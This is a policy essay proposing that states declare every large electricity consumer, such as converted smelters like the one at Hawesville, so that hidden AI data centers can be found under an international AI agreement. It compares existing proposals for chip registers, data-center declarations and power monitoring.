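# Declaring every large electricity consumer, whatever its stated use, to verify an AI agreement

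## Hidden data centers and converted industrial sites

Universal declaration is a possible rule for verifying that states comply with an international agreement on AI. Each member state would declare every site whose electricity supply or use exceeds a set threshold, whatever the site does with the power, so the list would include aluminum smelters, steel mills and mines as well as data centers. Inspectors could then visit a listed smelter and confirm that it still makes aluminum. The rule would cover industrial sites because a state trying to break the agreement unnoticed could install its AI chips at one of them. Training an advanced AI system takes a very large supply of power, and a new supply of that size can take years to build, but heavy industry already has many of them.

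### What a verifier has to establish

No treaty limits AI development today. Proposals for one vary widely in what states would have to report, but they mostly focus on computing, because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects in buildings. States might limit the size of training runs, the long calculations in which models learn from data, by forbidding runs above a certain number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Or they might limit the size of clusters, which are sets of chips wired together to work on one task, by forbidding anyone to hold more than a certain number of chips without supervision.

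Governments that sign an AI agreement would want proof that the others complied. A government that limits its AI work while a rival secretly continues only puts itself at a disadvantage. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse limits they cannot check. The paper divides the checking into two tasks.

The first task is to check that a declared data center trained the model its owner reported, in the way the owner reported, and that the model has the properties the rules require. The second is to establish that no large undeclared computing exists. A known data center might do more work than its owner admits, or a state might have data centers or large scattered collections of chips that it has kept secret. Nuclear inspectors make much the same distinction between correctness (whether what a state declared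 is true) and completeness (whether it declared everything it had to). Baker and colleagues define "large" as thousands of AI chips running for several months, which excludes universities, small firms and nearly everyone else.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and think that states could eventually have several ways both to check declared data centers and to find hidden ones. Three of the layers depend on hardware, namely security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. But inspectors can install taps and meters only in data centers they know about. Finding hidden ones depends more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. They count satellite images among the "less robust" supplements. The search for hidden sites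 is therefore probably the weaker part of the scheme for now, and converted industrial sites would make it harder.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and chips

Megawatts (MW) measure how fast a site draws electricity, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure how much it uses over a period. A site that draws 10 MW continuously uses 240 MWh in a day and 87,600 MWh in a year. A foundry with a 40 MW supply that runs its furnaces at full power a quarter of the time also uses 87,600 MWh in a year, so the two sites look identical in annual electricity statistics. Yet the foundry's supply could power four times as many chips as the first site's, if the owner ran them day and night.

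Connection capacity is the most power, in megawatts, that a site's supply can deliver, whether or not the site uses it. It is often more useful than actual consumption for finding sites that could host a data center, because it may not fall when a factory cuts production or shuts.

NVIDIA rates its H100, a 2022 data-center chip commonly used as a yardstick, at up to 700 watts. Each chip draws about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included, so ten thousand H100s draw about 10 to 15 MW. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips provide it. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the same power supply can support more H100-equivalents over time, which makes it harder to set a threshold in megawatts.

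A site's power supply gives a rough but useful estimate of the training runs it could support. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, and a large run might sustain a third of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. They would need 10 to 15 MW, which is small by the standards of heavy industry.

### The smelter at Hawesville

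An aluminum smelter operated at Hawesville, Kentucky, on the Ohio River, from 1969 until 2022. Its owner, Century Aluminum, closed it and blamed the rise in natural gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Plautz 2026, *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*). More than 600 people lost their jobs, but the power lines remained in place.

TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner and now develops data centers, bought the site in 2026. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, reports that the purchase closed on February 2 and included more than 250 buildable acres, multiple high-voltage transmission lines, a substation that was still energized and a direct connection to the regional network. The seller kept a 6.8% stake in the project. The sale needed no regulator's approval.

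A later filing, the energy plan that TeraWulf (2026) sent to the Kentucky government in August, describes a 482 MW data center under construction on the site. The plan quotes Big Rivers Electric, the cooperative that owns the transmission lines, as saying that the 482 MW of capacity is the same infrastructure that formerly served the smelter. *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*, an article on the trade news site AlCircle, also reports that the 482 MW connection survived the closure intact. Plautz put the available power at about 480 MW, with room for TeraWulf to add more.

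If each H100 uses 1 to 1.5 kW, 482 MW would power roughly 320,000 to 480,000 of them. If they worked together as efficiently as the 10,000 in the earlier example, they would finish that 100-day run in two or three days.

Some of the supply goes to cooling and other overheads rather than to the servers. On July 6, TeraWulf (2026) announced a signed 20-year lease with the AI company Anthropic and gave the campus's "critical IT load", the power available to the computing equipment, as about 401 MW. The August energy plan has a lower figure, about 370 MW, from TeraWulf's answer to the state's attorney general. The overheads account for between a sixth and a quarter of the connection, depending on which figure is right.

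An old smelter suits this purpose because it already has the power lines, which are slow to build. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026) pointed to the transmission and fiber-optic lines already on the 790-acre campus and noted that new overhead power lines can take years. Smelters and data centers both draw a huge and nearly constant flow of power, so a supply built for one fits the other without much alteration. The data center also usually has more money behind it. Plautz contrasts smelters, which have thin margins and need cheap power, with technology companies willing to pay for expensive contracts.

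Developers are also considering other industrial sites in Kentucky besides Hawesville, including a former steel mill, former coal mines and the closed uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, according to AlCircle. The Paducah plant once used more than 3 gigawatts (3,000 MW), and the US Department of Energy plans a 1.8 GW data center there. Some bitcoin miners are converting their sites too. TeraWulf is refitting parts of its mine at Lake Mariner, New York, for AI and similar computing. In the third quarter of 2026 its mining revenue fell by about 69% from a year earlier, while revenue from leasing computing space grew to 83% of its total, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026).

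The Hawesville data center is not yet running. TeraWulf (2026) said in its third-quarter results on November 6, 2026, that Google would provide credit support for the project's financing and that the engineering firm Fluor had signed a contract covering three data center buildings. The company expects to finish the first phases in late 2027 and the last by the second quarter of 2028. In July it had expected the full 401 MW by early 2028.

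### The same conversion in secret

This conversion was public and lawful throughout. TeraWulf is listed on Nasdaq, so it discloses its purchases and leases to investors. Big Rivers needed the Kentucky Public Service Commission's consent to the electricity contract, which the commission gave in a public final order on August 21, 2026 (*Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation*, 2026). The commission had earlier held a hearing at the county high school, where residents objected to the project over electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water use, according to the public radio station WEKU (2026).

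If a government did the same thing and wanted to hide it from other countries, there would be no investor notices, docket or hearing, and they would have to rely on what they could see from a distance.

Satellite images of the former smelter at Hawesville would show power lines and a substation that look much as they have for decades. They would probably also show construction, since TeraWulf expects to employ 800 to 1,000 builders there, and three new halls with cooling equipment are easy to see from above. A more patient government could try to fit the racks into the smelter's existing buildings, though this would be less convenient. An analyst might also notice the workforce shrink. TeraWulf plans about 95 full-time employees of its own, plus an unstated number from Anthropic, on a site where more than 600 people used to work. None of this would prove that the site was used for AI computing,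 because ordinary factories also add halls and lay people off.

Electricity records would be much more informative. Big Rivers lost roughly $40 million in transmission revenue between the smelter's closure and the summer of 2026, so the utility's accounts clearly show the shutdown, and they will show the new load just as clearly. But in a secret conversion, the utility would answer to the government hiding the data center. And if that government switched from smelting to computing with no idle years in between, even the meter readings might show only a dip during the changeover.

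Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, doubted in a 2024 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that outsiders would notice if China built a very large AI data center. He argued that China was building so many factories that another gigawatt of demand would hardly stand out. He also believed that the world's largest aluminum mill was in China and drew more than 5 GW, and he asked whether anyone could tell if it stopped making aluminum and started "making AI." He said, "I don't know if we could tell," since China could easily set up other mills to replace the lost metal.

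Patel was speaking off the cuff and did not discuss what satellites, trade data or informants might detect. He gave the 5 GW figure from memory, but his argument does not depend on it, because Hawesville, at less than a tenth of that size, could power several hundred thousand chips. His remark about replacement mills is more important because it addresses the most obvious sign of a conversion, a drop in a country's aluminum output, which would mean little if other plants made up the difference.

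The interviewer concluded, with good reason, that outsiders would have to control the chips because they could not control the power. TeraWulf expects the servers and other computing equipment at Hawesville to cost around $10 billion, and purchases on that scale can be traced if the seller is a foreign company that keeps records. Chips are harder to trace when a state makes its own or buys from smugglers. Patel mentioned both in China's case, although he thought the smuggled quantities were small. A verifier who did not fully trust the chip count would still want to know where the chips could be running.

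Patel's example is a mill that stops production. A state could also leave the mill running and put computing behind the same supply, which looks harder to detect. If a smelter with Hawesville's connection gave up 5% of its power, it would free about 24 MW, enough for 16,000 to 24,000 H100s. In the same interview, Patel estimated that the company behind what then seemed to be the best Chinese models had 10,000 or 16,000 chips. Leading clusters have grown a great deal since 2024, so a site of this size would not hold a frontier project today. It would still fall within what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, and it could break an agreement with a low limit. The smelter would still take in ore and ship metal at 95% of its old rate, with nearly all of its old workforce, and its total draw on the grid need not change.

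## What existing proposals would have states declare

If a government hid chips in a smelter, published proposals for an AI agreement would require it to report the chips, and sometimes the data center that holds them, but none seems to require it to report the smelter itself.

A government could accept any of four duties, which are easy to confuse. It could declare its data centers above some size. It could register its AI chips, recording where each one is and who owns it, whatever kind of building it is in. It could let others monitor its electricity use by searching grid and meter records for loads that look like computing. Or it could accept universal declaration and list every large electricity consumer, including smelters.

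A government that hides a cluster will leave it out of both its chip register and its list of data centers, so neither list can expose the cluster by itself. Exposing it requires other evidence, such as a chip maker's sales records or an unusual electricity bill.

### Registering chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has published a full draft treaty with a detailed duty to register chips. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to postpone AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

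Article V of the draft covers any cluster of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links, or work together over a network. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every such cluster on its territory, move it into a facility declared to the treaty's technical body, and hand over a register. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips. States would update it at least every 90 days and would need the technical body's approval, with 14 days' notice, before moving any AI chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a shared facility and use them remotely.

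The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster just under the limit could not finish a banned run in a useful time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. At 1 to 1.5 kW each, they draw 16 to 24 kW, less than 1/20,000 of the connection capacity at Hawesville, so no workable threshold on a site's power supply would catch a cluster that small.

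Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find and 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. To find small clusters, they rely on domestic authorities, who can demand reports, follow sales records, interview technicians and send in the police. This works if the government wants to find the chips, but if it is hiding them itself, other states would have to rely on their intelligence services and on challenge inspections.

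Under Article X, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours after a challenge inspection is called. Meanwhile, officials from other states could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would receive at most 20 of these inspections a year. The treaty's executive council would first have to approve each one by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps the 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 but requires only a majority of the council. A suspected state on the council could then no longer block an inspection alone, provided there were enough other members to outvote it. In both versions the inspected state must also approve the inspectors.

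Twenty visits a year might be enough to follow up a few strong suspicions, but would not be enough to check every smelter and steel mill in a large country.

Chips might eventually report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which servers in known places send a signal to a chip and time its reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. This would work as well for a chip in a smelter as for one in a data center. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought that 2024 chips probably could not protect their keys from a capable government, and that better ones would take at least two years.

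### Declaring data centers

Until such chips exist, Scher and Thiergart would have states report which data centers house AI chips, count and identify the chips there, and keep a register up to date. Inspectors would check that a random sample of the chips was present. If visits seemed too infrequent to catch a state moving chips out, cameras and perimeter controls would provide continuous monitoring.

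Scher and Thiergart also considered a broader duty, under which a state would report all its medium or large data centers, for instance those above 5 MW, whether or not they held AI chips. This resembles universal declaration because sites would be listed according to their power supply. They preferred to track chips, partly because some data centers run classified government networks that no state would want to show to foreign inspectors. Inspectors would also have hundreds or thousands of sites to visit, most of them unrelated to AI. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI.

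Scher and Thiergart also doubted that a search for data centers would succeed. Developers are getting better at training one model across distant sites, so a state could divide a large training run among clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they thought a government could probably hide one that size. New AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories, where inspectors could start tracking them.

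The complaint about wasted visits applies even more strongly to smelters, nearly all of which contain no AI chips. But tracking chips from the factory does not account for those already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's view in 2024 that the smuggled quantities were small. Even 100,000 H100s would need only 100 to 150 MW, less than a third of the power supply at Hawesville. Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and searching for sites, and think that searching for data centers might work if the agreement only required finding those with more than 50,000 chips.

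### Monitoring electricity

Baker and colleagues would use power meters to check declared data centers. The owner would report what the chips had been doing, and the meter readings would help estimate the chips' total computing. If the reported work fell short of that total, the chips had probably done something the owner left out. Baker and colleagues would therefore have states declare how they use large-scale computing, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential.

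Other proposals would use electricity consumption to find unreported data centers. Wasil and colleagues suggested this early, in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024). Scher and Thiergart replied that it probably would not work against a state that spread its training over many small sites. The computing that chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same violation needs less power over time. A state might also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart cite the US Navy's reactors, at least 100 of them, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, as a sign that a government could find other power for a covert project.

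Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about large sites. They rate electricity monitoring as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no rating for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. A large supply needs transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and burying them would take a long time and be visible too. They also expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But transmission lines would not reveal that a smelter had been converted into a data center, because the smelter would already have them.

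The most recent of these proposals, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, gives electricity a more central place. It came out of an April 2026 workshop held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analyzed the centre's database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that international bodies responsible for inspection under a treaty use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states do when they inspect each other. They take this as support for continuous monitoring in an AI treaty, with visits as a backup.

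The "Global AI Monitoring Network" proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would combine power-grid data, semiconductor export records, cloud-computing usage patterns, and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site if the network showed an anomaly or another state asked them to, and would also make routine visits to the most important facilities. A sufficiently anomalous reading would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The proposers want the trigger to be automatic because states have often declined to demand such inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally.

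The automatic trigger would remove a weakness of the MIRI draft, in which the United States or China could veto an inspection. But the trigger requires an anomaly, and the smelter that gives 5% of its power to chips while keeping its total draw constant would not produce one in grid data. The rest of the network would help only if it had detected the chips. The Uppsala proposal does not set a size above which a state must declare a site, or specify who would supply the grid data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect individual states to keep control of some of this monitoring, as they have with spy satellites.

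### Where verification fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals to find out which part of verification would fail first if an agreement had to cover smaller and smaller amounts of computing. They chose proposals that describe verification or enforcement in substantial detail. Four are the MIRI treaty and the proposals by Wasil, by Baker, and by Scher and Thiergart. The other four, all from 2025, are *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues and three broader plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Miotti and colleagues, and by Aguirre.

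The table covers four of the measures and shows which proposals include each one, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column gives the smallest cluster that a proposal would license or monitor, converted to H100s where the proposal used operations per second.

| Proposal | Register of chip locations | Challenge inspections | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Smallest supervised cluster |
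|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | none given |
| Scher and Thiergart | yes | yes | yes | yes | none given |
| Baker and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | none given |
| Harack and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes | about 100 H100s |
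| Aguirre | yes | no | no | no | about 1,000 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no | yes | no | no | none given |

Seven of the eight proposals would register where chips are, and five would monitor power. Wasil and colleagues rely on established methods such as inspections, aircraft, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues add technical checks on what the chips are doing, inside the chips and on equipment around them. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include none of the methods for finding hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

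Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three problems: preventing escape, so that no supervised chip does forbidden work; preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a supervised facility; and detecting hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared. The proposals pay most attention to preventing escape.

Preventing escape does not get much harder as clusters shrink, because inspectors know where each chip is and can, in the worst case, have the building's power cut. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition also remains feasible, because few companies make the essential parts and equipment. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. If production escaped control, the coalition could halt it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge both problems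 solvable in principle today, though some of the technology is unfinished and lower limits would raise the cost.

Hidden capacity quickly gets harder to detect as sites shrink, because smaller sites give off weaker signals and look like more of the buildings around them. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and draws 100 kW, an ordinary load for a medium-sized business.

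Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and much harder to find below that. The evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers from satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

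Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could have a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents without anyone being able to rule it out, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They base a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If each drew as much power as an H100, a million chips would need the power supply of two or three sites like Hawesville.

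Koopmanschap and Barten describe power monitoring as a search of utility records for high, flat, continuous loads. A 10 MW load of this kind is easy to see, but it could also come from a smelter, chip factory, paper mill, chemical plant or bitcoin mine. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. The size of the load therefore cannot identify a site as an AI data center. The method also requires the utility's cooperation, and a state can evade it by generating its own power.

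They recommend combining electricity records with images, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. A converted smelter could pass both checks, since smelters are expected to be large and use a lot of power. The cooling equipment might still reveal it, but Koopmanschap and Barten assume a small building in their argument about cooling. In the US survey they cite, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Smelters are not commercial buildings, but a cooling array that looks strange beside a small warehouse would presumably attract less attention on an industrial site.

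The study considers only technical feasibility, not legal objections, sovereignty, or how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if states controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. On that view, a list of industrial sites would be most useful at the start, and would matter later mainly if some new chips escaped that control.

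### Proposals closest to universal declaration

The closest published idea is in an appendix to the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors should be able to visit any facility found using anomalously high power. They add that this "might involve sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters" to check that nobody has secretly turned them into data centers. In their timetable, international verifiers would be investigating every site with especially high or anomalous power use, including smelters and desalination plants, by about the tenth day of the agreement.

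Articles V and X, the treaty's main provisions on declarations and inspections, do not require a state to list its smelters, so inspectors would have to find them, which would probably be easy, and then get in. They could cite Article V, which promises timely access to "relevant facilities", but a government could argue that a smelter is not one. Otherwise they would need a challenge inspection, which is subject to the veto and the limit of 20. Scher and colleagues also do not specify how much power counts as especially high, or whether inspectors would return after the first visit. If inspectors did not return, a state could pass the inspection and then convert the smelter.

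Scher and Thiergart's example sets a 5 MW threshold and puts the duty to declare on the state, but it covers only data centers. The Uppsala network would take in grid data that covers smelters, but inspectors would not learn from it which sites to visit until something looked wrong.

Universal declaration would extend these ideas by combining a power threshold, industrial sites and a standing duty on the state to report them. Nobody seems to have proposed all three together. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the eight proposals' measures into 34 kinds, and none is a duty to declare large consumers. Their categories are broad, though. Power monitoring presumably includes the MIRI suggestion about smelters, and could easily include a similar remark from another proposal.

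Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis rests on the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement should be under control, and by capacity they mean chips. Declaring every large electricity consumer would stretch that principle to cover sites where chips could be installed later. A smelter without chips cannot train an AI model, but its owner would still have to report it, much as chemical companies already report ordinary plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

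### What governments have discussed

No government appears to have accepted any of the four duties as part of an international AI agreement. The closest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. The American announcement included a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). There is no public sign that the two governments have discussed declaring chips, data centers or power supplies.

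Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist, and they outlined six stages of talks that might lead to the treaty. In the first, the two governments would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin to track hardware. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, notify each other before major training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would include the locations and capacities of data centers. The governments would not negotiate a ban on large training runs or the duty to gather chips into declared facilities until the third stage.

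The channel announced in September resembles one part of the second stage. The yearly reports would be a much larger step, because each government would give its main rival a list of sites that the rival might want to attack. Even then, the list would contain only data centers.

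## The argument for declaring every large electricity consumer

The argument for universal declaration has three premises:

1. Any computing large enough to break the agreement needs a large power supply.
2. A government can list every site on its territory that has such a supply.
3. Inspectors can visit any site on the list without accusing anyone.

If all three hold, a government that converts a smelter into a data center has three options. It can declare the data center, which then comes under the agreement's ordinary checks. It can keep calling the site a smelter and risk a visit. Or it can leave the site off the list, which breaks the agreement even if no one yet knows what is in the building.

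### How much power a violation needs

Whether a violation needs much power depends on what the agreement forbids. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would take nearly four months to do that much arithmetic, and 10,000 would take more than three years. That speed is about three times that of the 100-day run described earlier. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so a violation on this scale would need as much power as a large factory.

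The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would reach in 12 days while drawing 1 to 1.5 MW. Large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also draw about a megawatt around the clock, so a list of every site this size would be very long and mostly useless. Universal declaration therefore suits an agreement with high compute limits much better than one with low limits.

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year, so negotiators may have to lower even a high limit to keep forbidding the same models. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. If both trends continued, the power needed for a given result would fall almost fivefold a year, and a project that needed 130 MW one year would need about 27 MW the next. The fall would be slower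 for a government relying on old hidden chips, which do not become more efficient, or under a treaty that restricted research into better algorithms, as the MIRI draft would.

A government could also split a forbidden training run among sites too small to need declaring. This technique, distributed training, has matured quickly since 2023, according to an essay from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which presents it as an opportunity for smaller countries to pool their computing and energy.

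### Listing the sites and visiting them

Listing the sites is probably the easiest part. Someone built each connection, and a utility usually bills for it, so a government can get a list of its large consumers. Other governments can check parts of the list from satellite images, which show the transmission lines.

Sites that generate their own power are harder to cover. A remote mine might have no grid connection, so the output of its generators would have to count toward the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own power may make off-grid power look normal.

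The main reason to include ordinary industry is that an AI data center would be easy to hide there. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) is mostly about the seabed, where power and cooling are manageable but repairs are not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and common faults in such clusters need someone to unplug a part or clean it. Technicians can do this in a converted mill. Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building would be easier to use than the seabed or an excavated cavern, because the equipment can arrive in normal shipments and the staff would not attract attention. This judgment is plausible, but they did not study industrial buildings in the same detail.

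Inspectors would not need new technology for the visits. Scher and colleagues write that anyone inside a large data center can tell at once what it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, which gives some idea of what an established inspectorate can manage.

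The right to visit without an accusation is a political advantage because governments hesitate to accuse a powerful state or its allies. A routine inspection does not imply that the host is suspected. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They had a standing right to be there, so the United States did not have to allege a violation first.

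### Proof from a missing or false entry

Suppose inspectors find 20,000 AI chips in a former steel mill. If the agreement limits only training, the inspectors must show that the chips were used for a forbidden training run. The government can say they were used to forecast the weather, and the inspectors may be unable to disprove this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting chips with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so finding it does not show how it was used.

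Researchers are working on ways to check what chips have computed, but these generally need access to the data center before the run starts. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The taps would record hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against them. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that needs purpose-built hardware in data centers and another data center that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around methods based on chips, taps and sensors until the research advances substantially. A data center disguised as a steel mill would also have no taps, because nobody would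 have known to install them.

With universal declaration, inspectors would have much less to prove. For an unlisted site, they would need to show that its supply exceeds the threshold and that the government did not declare it. Satellite images of the substation, together with a utility's records, might be enough. For a site on the list, they would need to find server racks where the government had reported only furnaces. Claiming that the chips were forecasting the weather, or that the building was a bitcoin mine, would not help the government, because it had to declare those uses too.

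A chip register has some of the same legal effect as a register of electricity consumers. Under the MIRI draft, a hidden cluster of more than 16 H100s breaks the treaty whatever it computes. But someone has to find the chips first, whereas a large consumer's substation can be seen from outside the site.

Baker and colleagues discuss a comparable rule, in which a state's refusal to cooperate with verification would be a procedural violation. Other states could then presume that the refusal concealed a more serious violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A missing entry in the declaration could be treated the same way, and the government could rebut the presumption by opening the site promptly.

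A drawback is that some violations would be trivial. Among thousands of mills and mines, some operators will forget to report a new transformer. If every omission counted as a grave breach, governments would soon spend their time arguing about paperwork. It would be more sensible to let a state correct the entry when an unlisted site proves to be an ordinary mill, and to treat undeclared racks of chips as seriously as any other hidden data center. A state could still call the omission a mistake and remove the chips before anyone arrived, so inspectors would need access within a day or so, as in the MIRI draft's challenge inspections.

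Even clear evidence of an undeclared site would prove only that a government hid it. Other governments would still have to decide how strongly to respond without knowing which AI models, if any, that government had trained there.

### What operators would report

Operators could supply most of a minimum entry from their electricity bills and production records.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates, and a boundary around everything that shares the supply |
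| Operator | The company that runs the site, its owner, and any tenant with equipment there |
| Connection capacity | The most power the supply can deliver, in MW, whether or not the site uses it |
| Annual energy | Electricity used in the past year, in MWh |
| Main activity | What the site makes and how much, plus the power and type of any computing equipment, even if the answer is zero |
| On-site generation | The capacity of all generators, in MW, and their output over the year |
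| Change of use | Any planned closure or conversion, its size and its starting date |

Each entry should include a figure for computing equipment because a site may be only partly converted to computing. A smelter that gives 5% of its power to chips still mainly makes aluminum, so an entry listing only its main activity would be accurate. If the operator also has to report computing equipment, it must either disclose the chips or falsely report none.

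States could submit their first lists within 120 days, the period that the MIRI draft allows for registering chips, and update them every year. They should report a change of use without waiting for the annual update. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the same notice could apply before the first AI chips arrive at an industrial site. States should declare plans for a new hall or a larger conversion earlier, when the operator commits to them.

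### Four hard cases

An idle smelter uses little electricity, so a list based only on consumption would drop it just as it became available for conversion. The threshold should therefore cover the electricity a site could draw as well as what it uses. At Hawesville, the owner would have reported the closure in 2022 and then filed an entry each year showing a connection of about 480 MW, little energy use, no production and no computing. TeraWulf would have become the operator in February 2026 and declared the planned data center by July at the latest, when it announced the lease to Anthropic. That was more than a year before the first phases were due. If the conversion had never happened, the site would have stayed on the list until someone removed the transformers or the lines and inspectors confirmed the removal. The MIRI draft treats broken AI chips the same way, counting them as working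 until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.

A data hall on a steel mill's land might belong to another company, have its own meter and draw too little power to reach the threshold. If operators could count each tenant separately, a mill could host several such halls without declaring any of them. Everything behind the same supply should therefore count as one site, and the mill should report the hall in its own entry, first as a planned change and then every year. If the hall contains AI chips, the state would also have to list them on any chip register, and inspectors could compare the register with the mill's entry.

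The mill's operator need not declare the ordinary computers that run its furnaces and payroll, but this exemption has to be small. An allowance of 1 MW would power roughly 700 to 1,000 H100s, which could pass the MIRI draft's limit in less than three weeks. The agreement's limit on clusters is a better guide to the size of the exemption than the much higher threshold for declaring a site.

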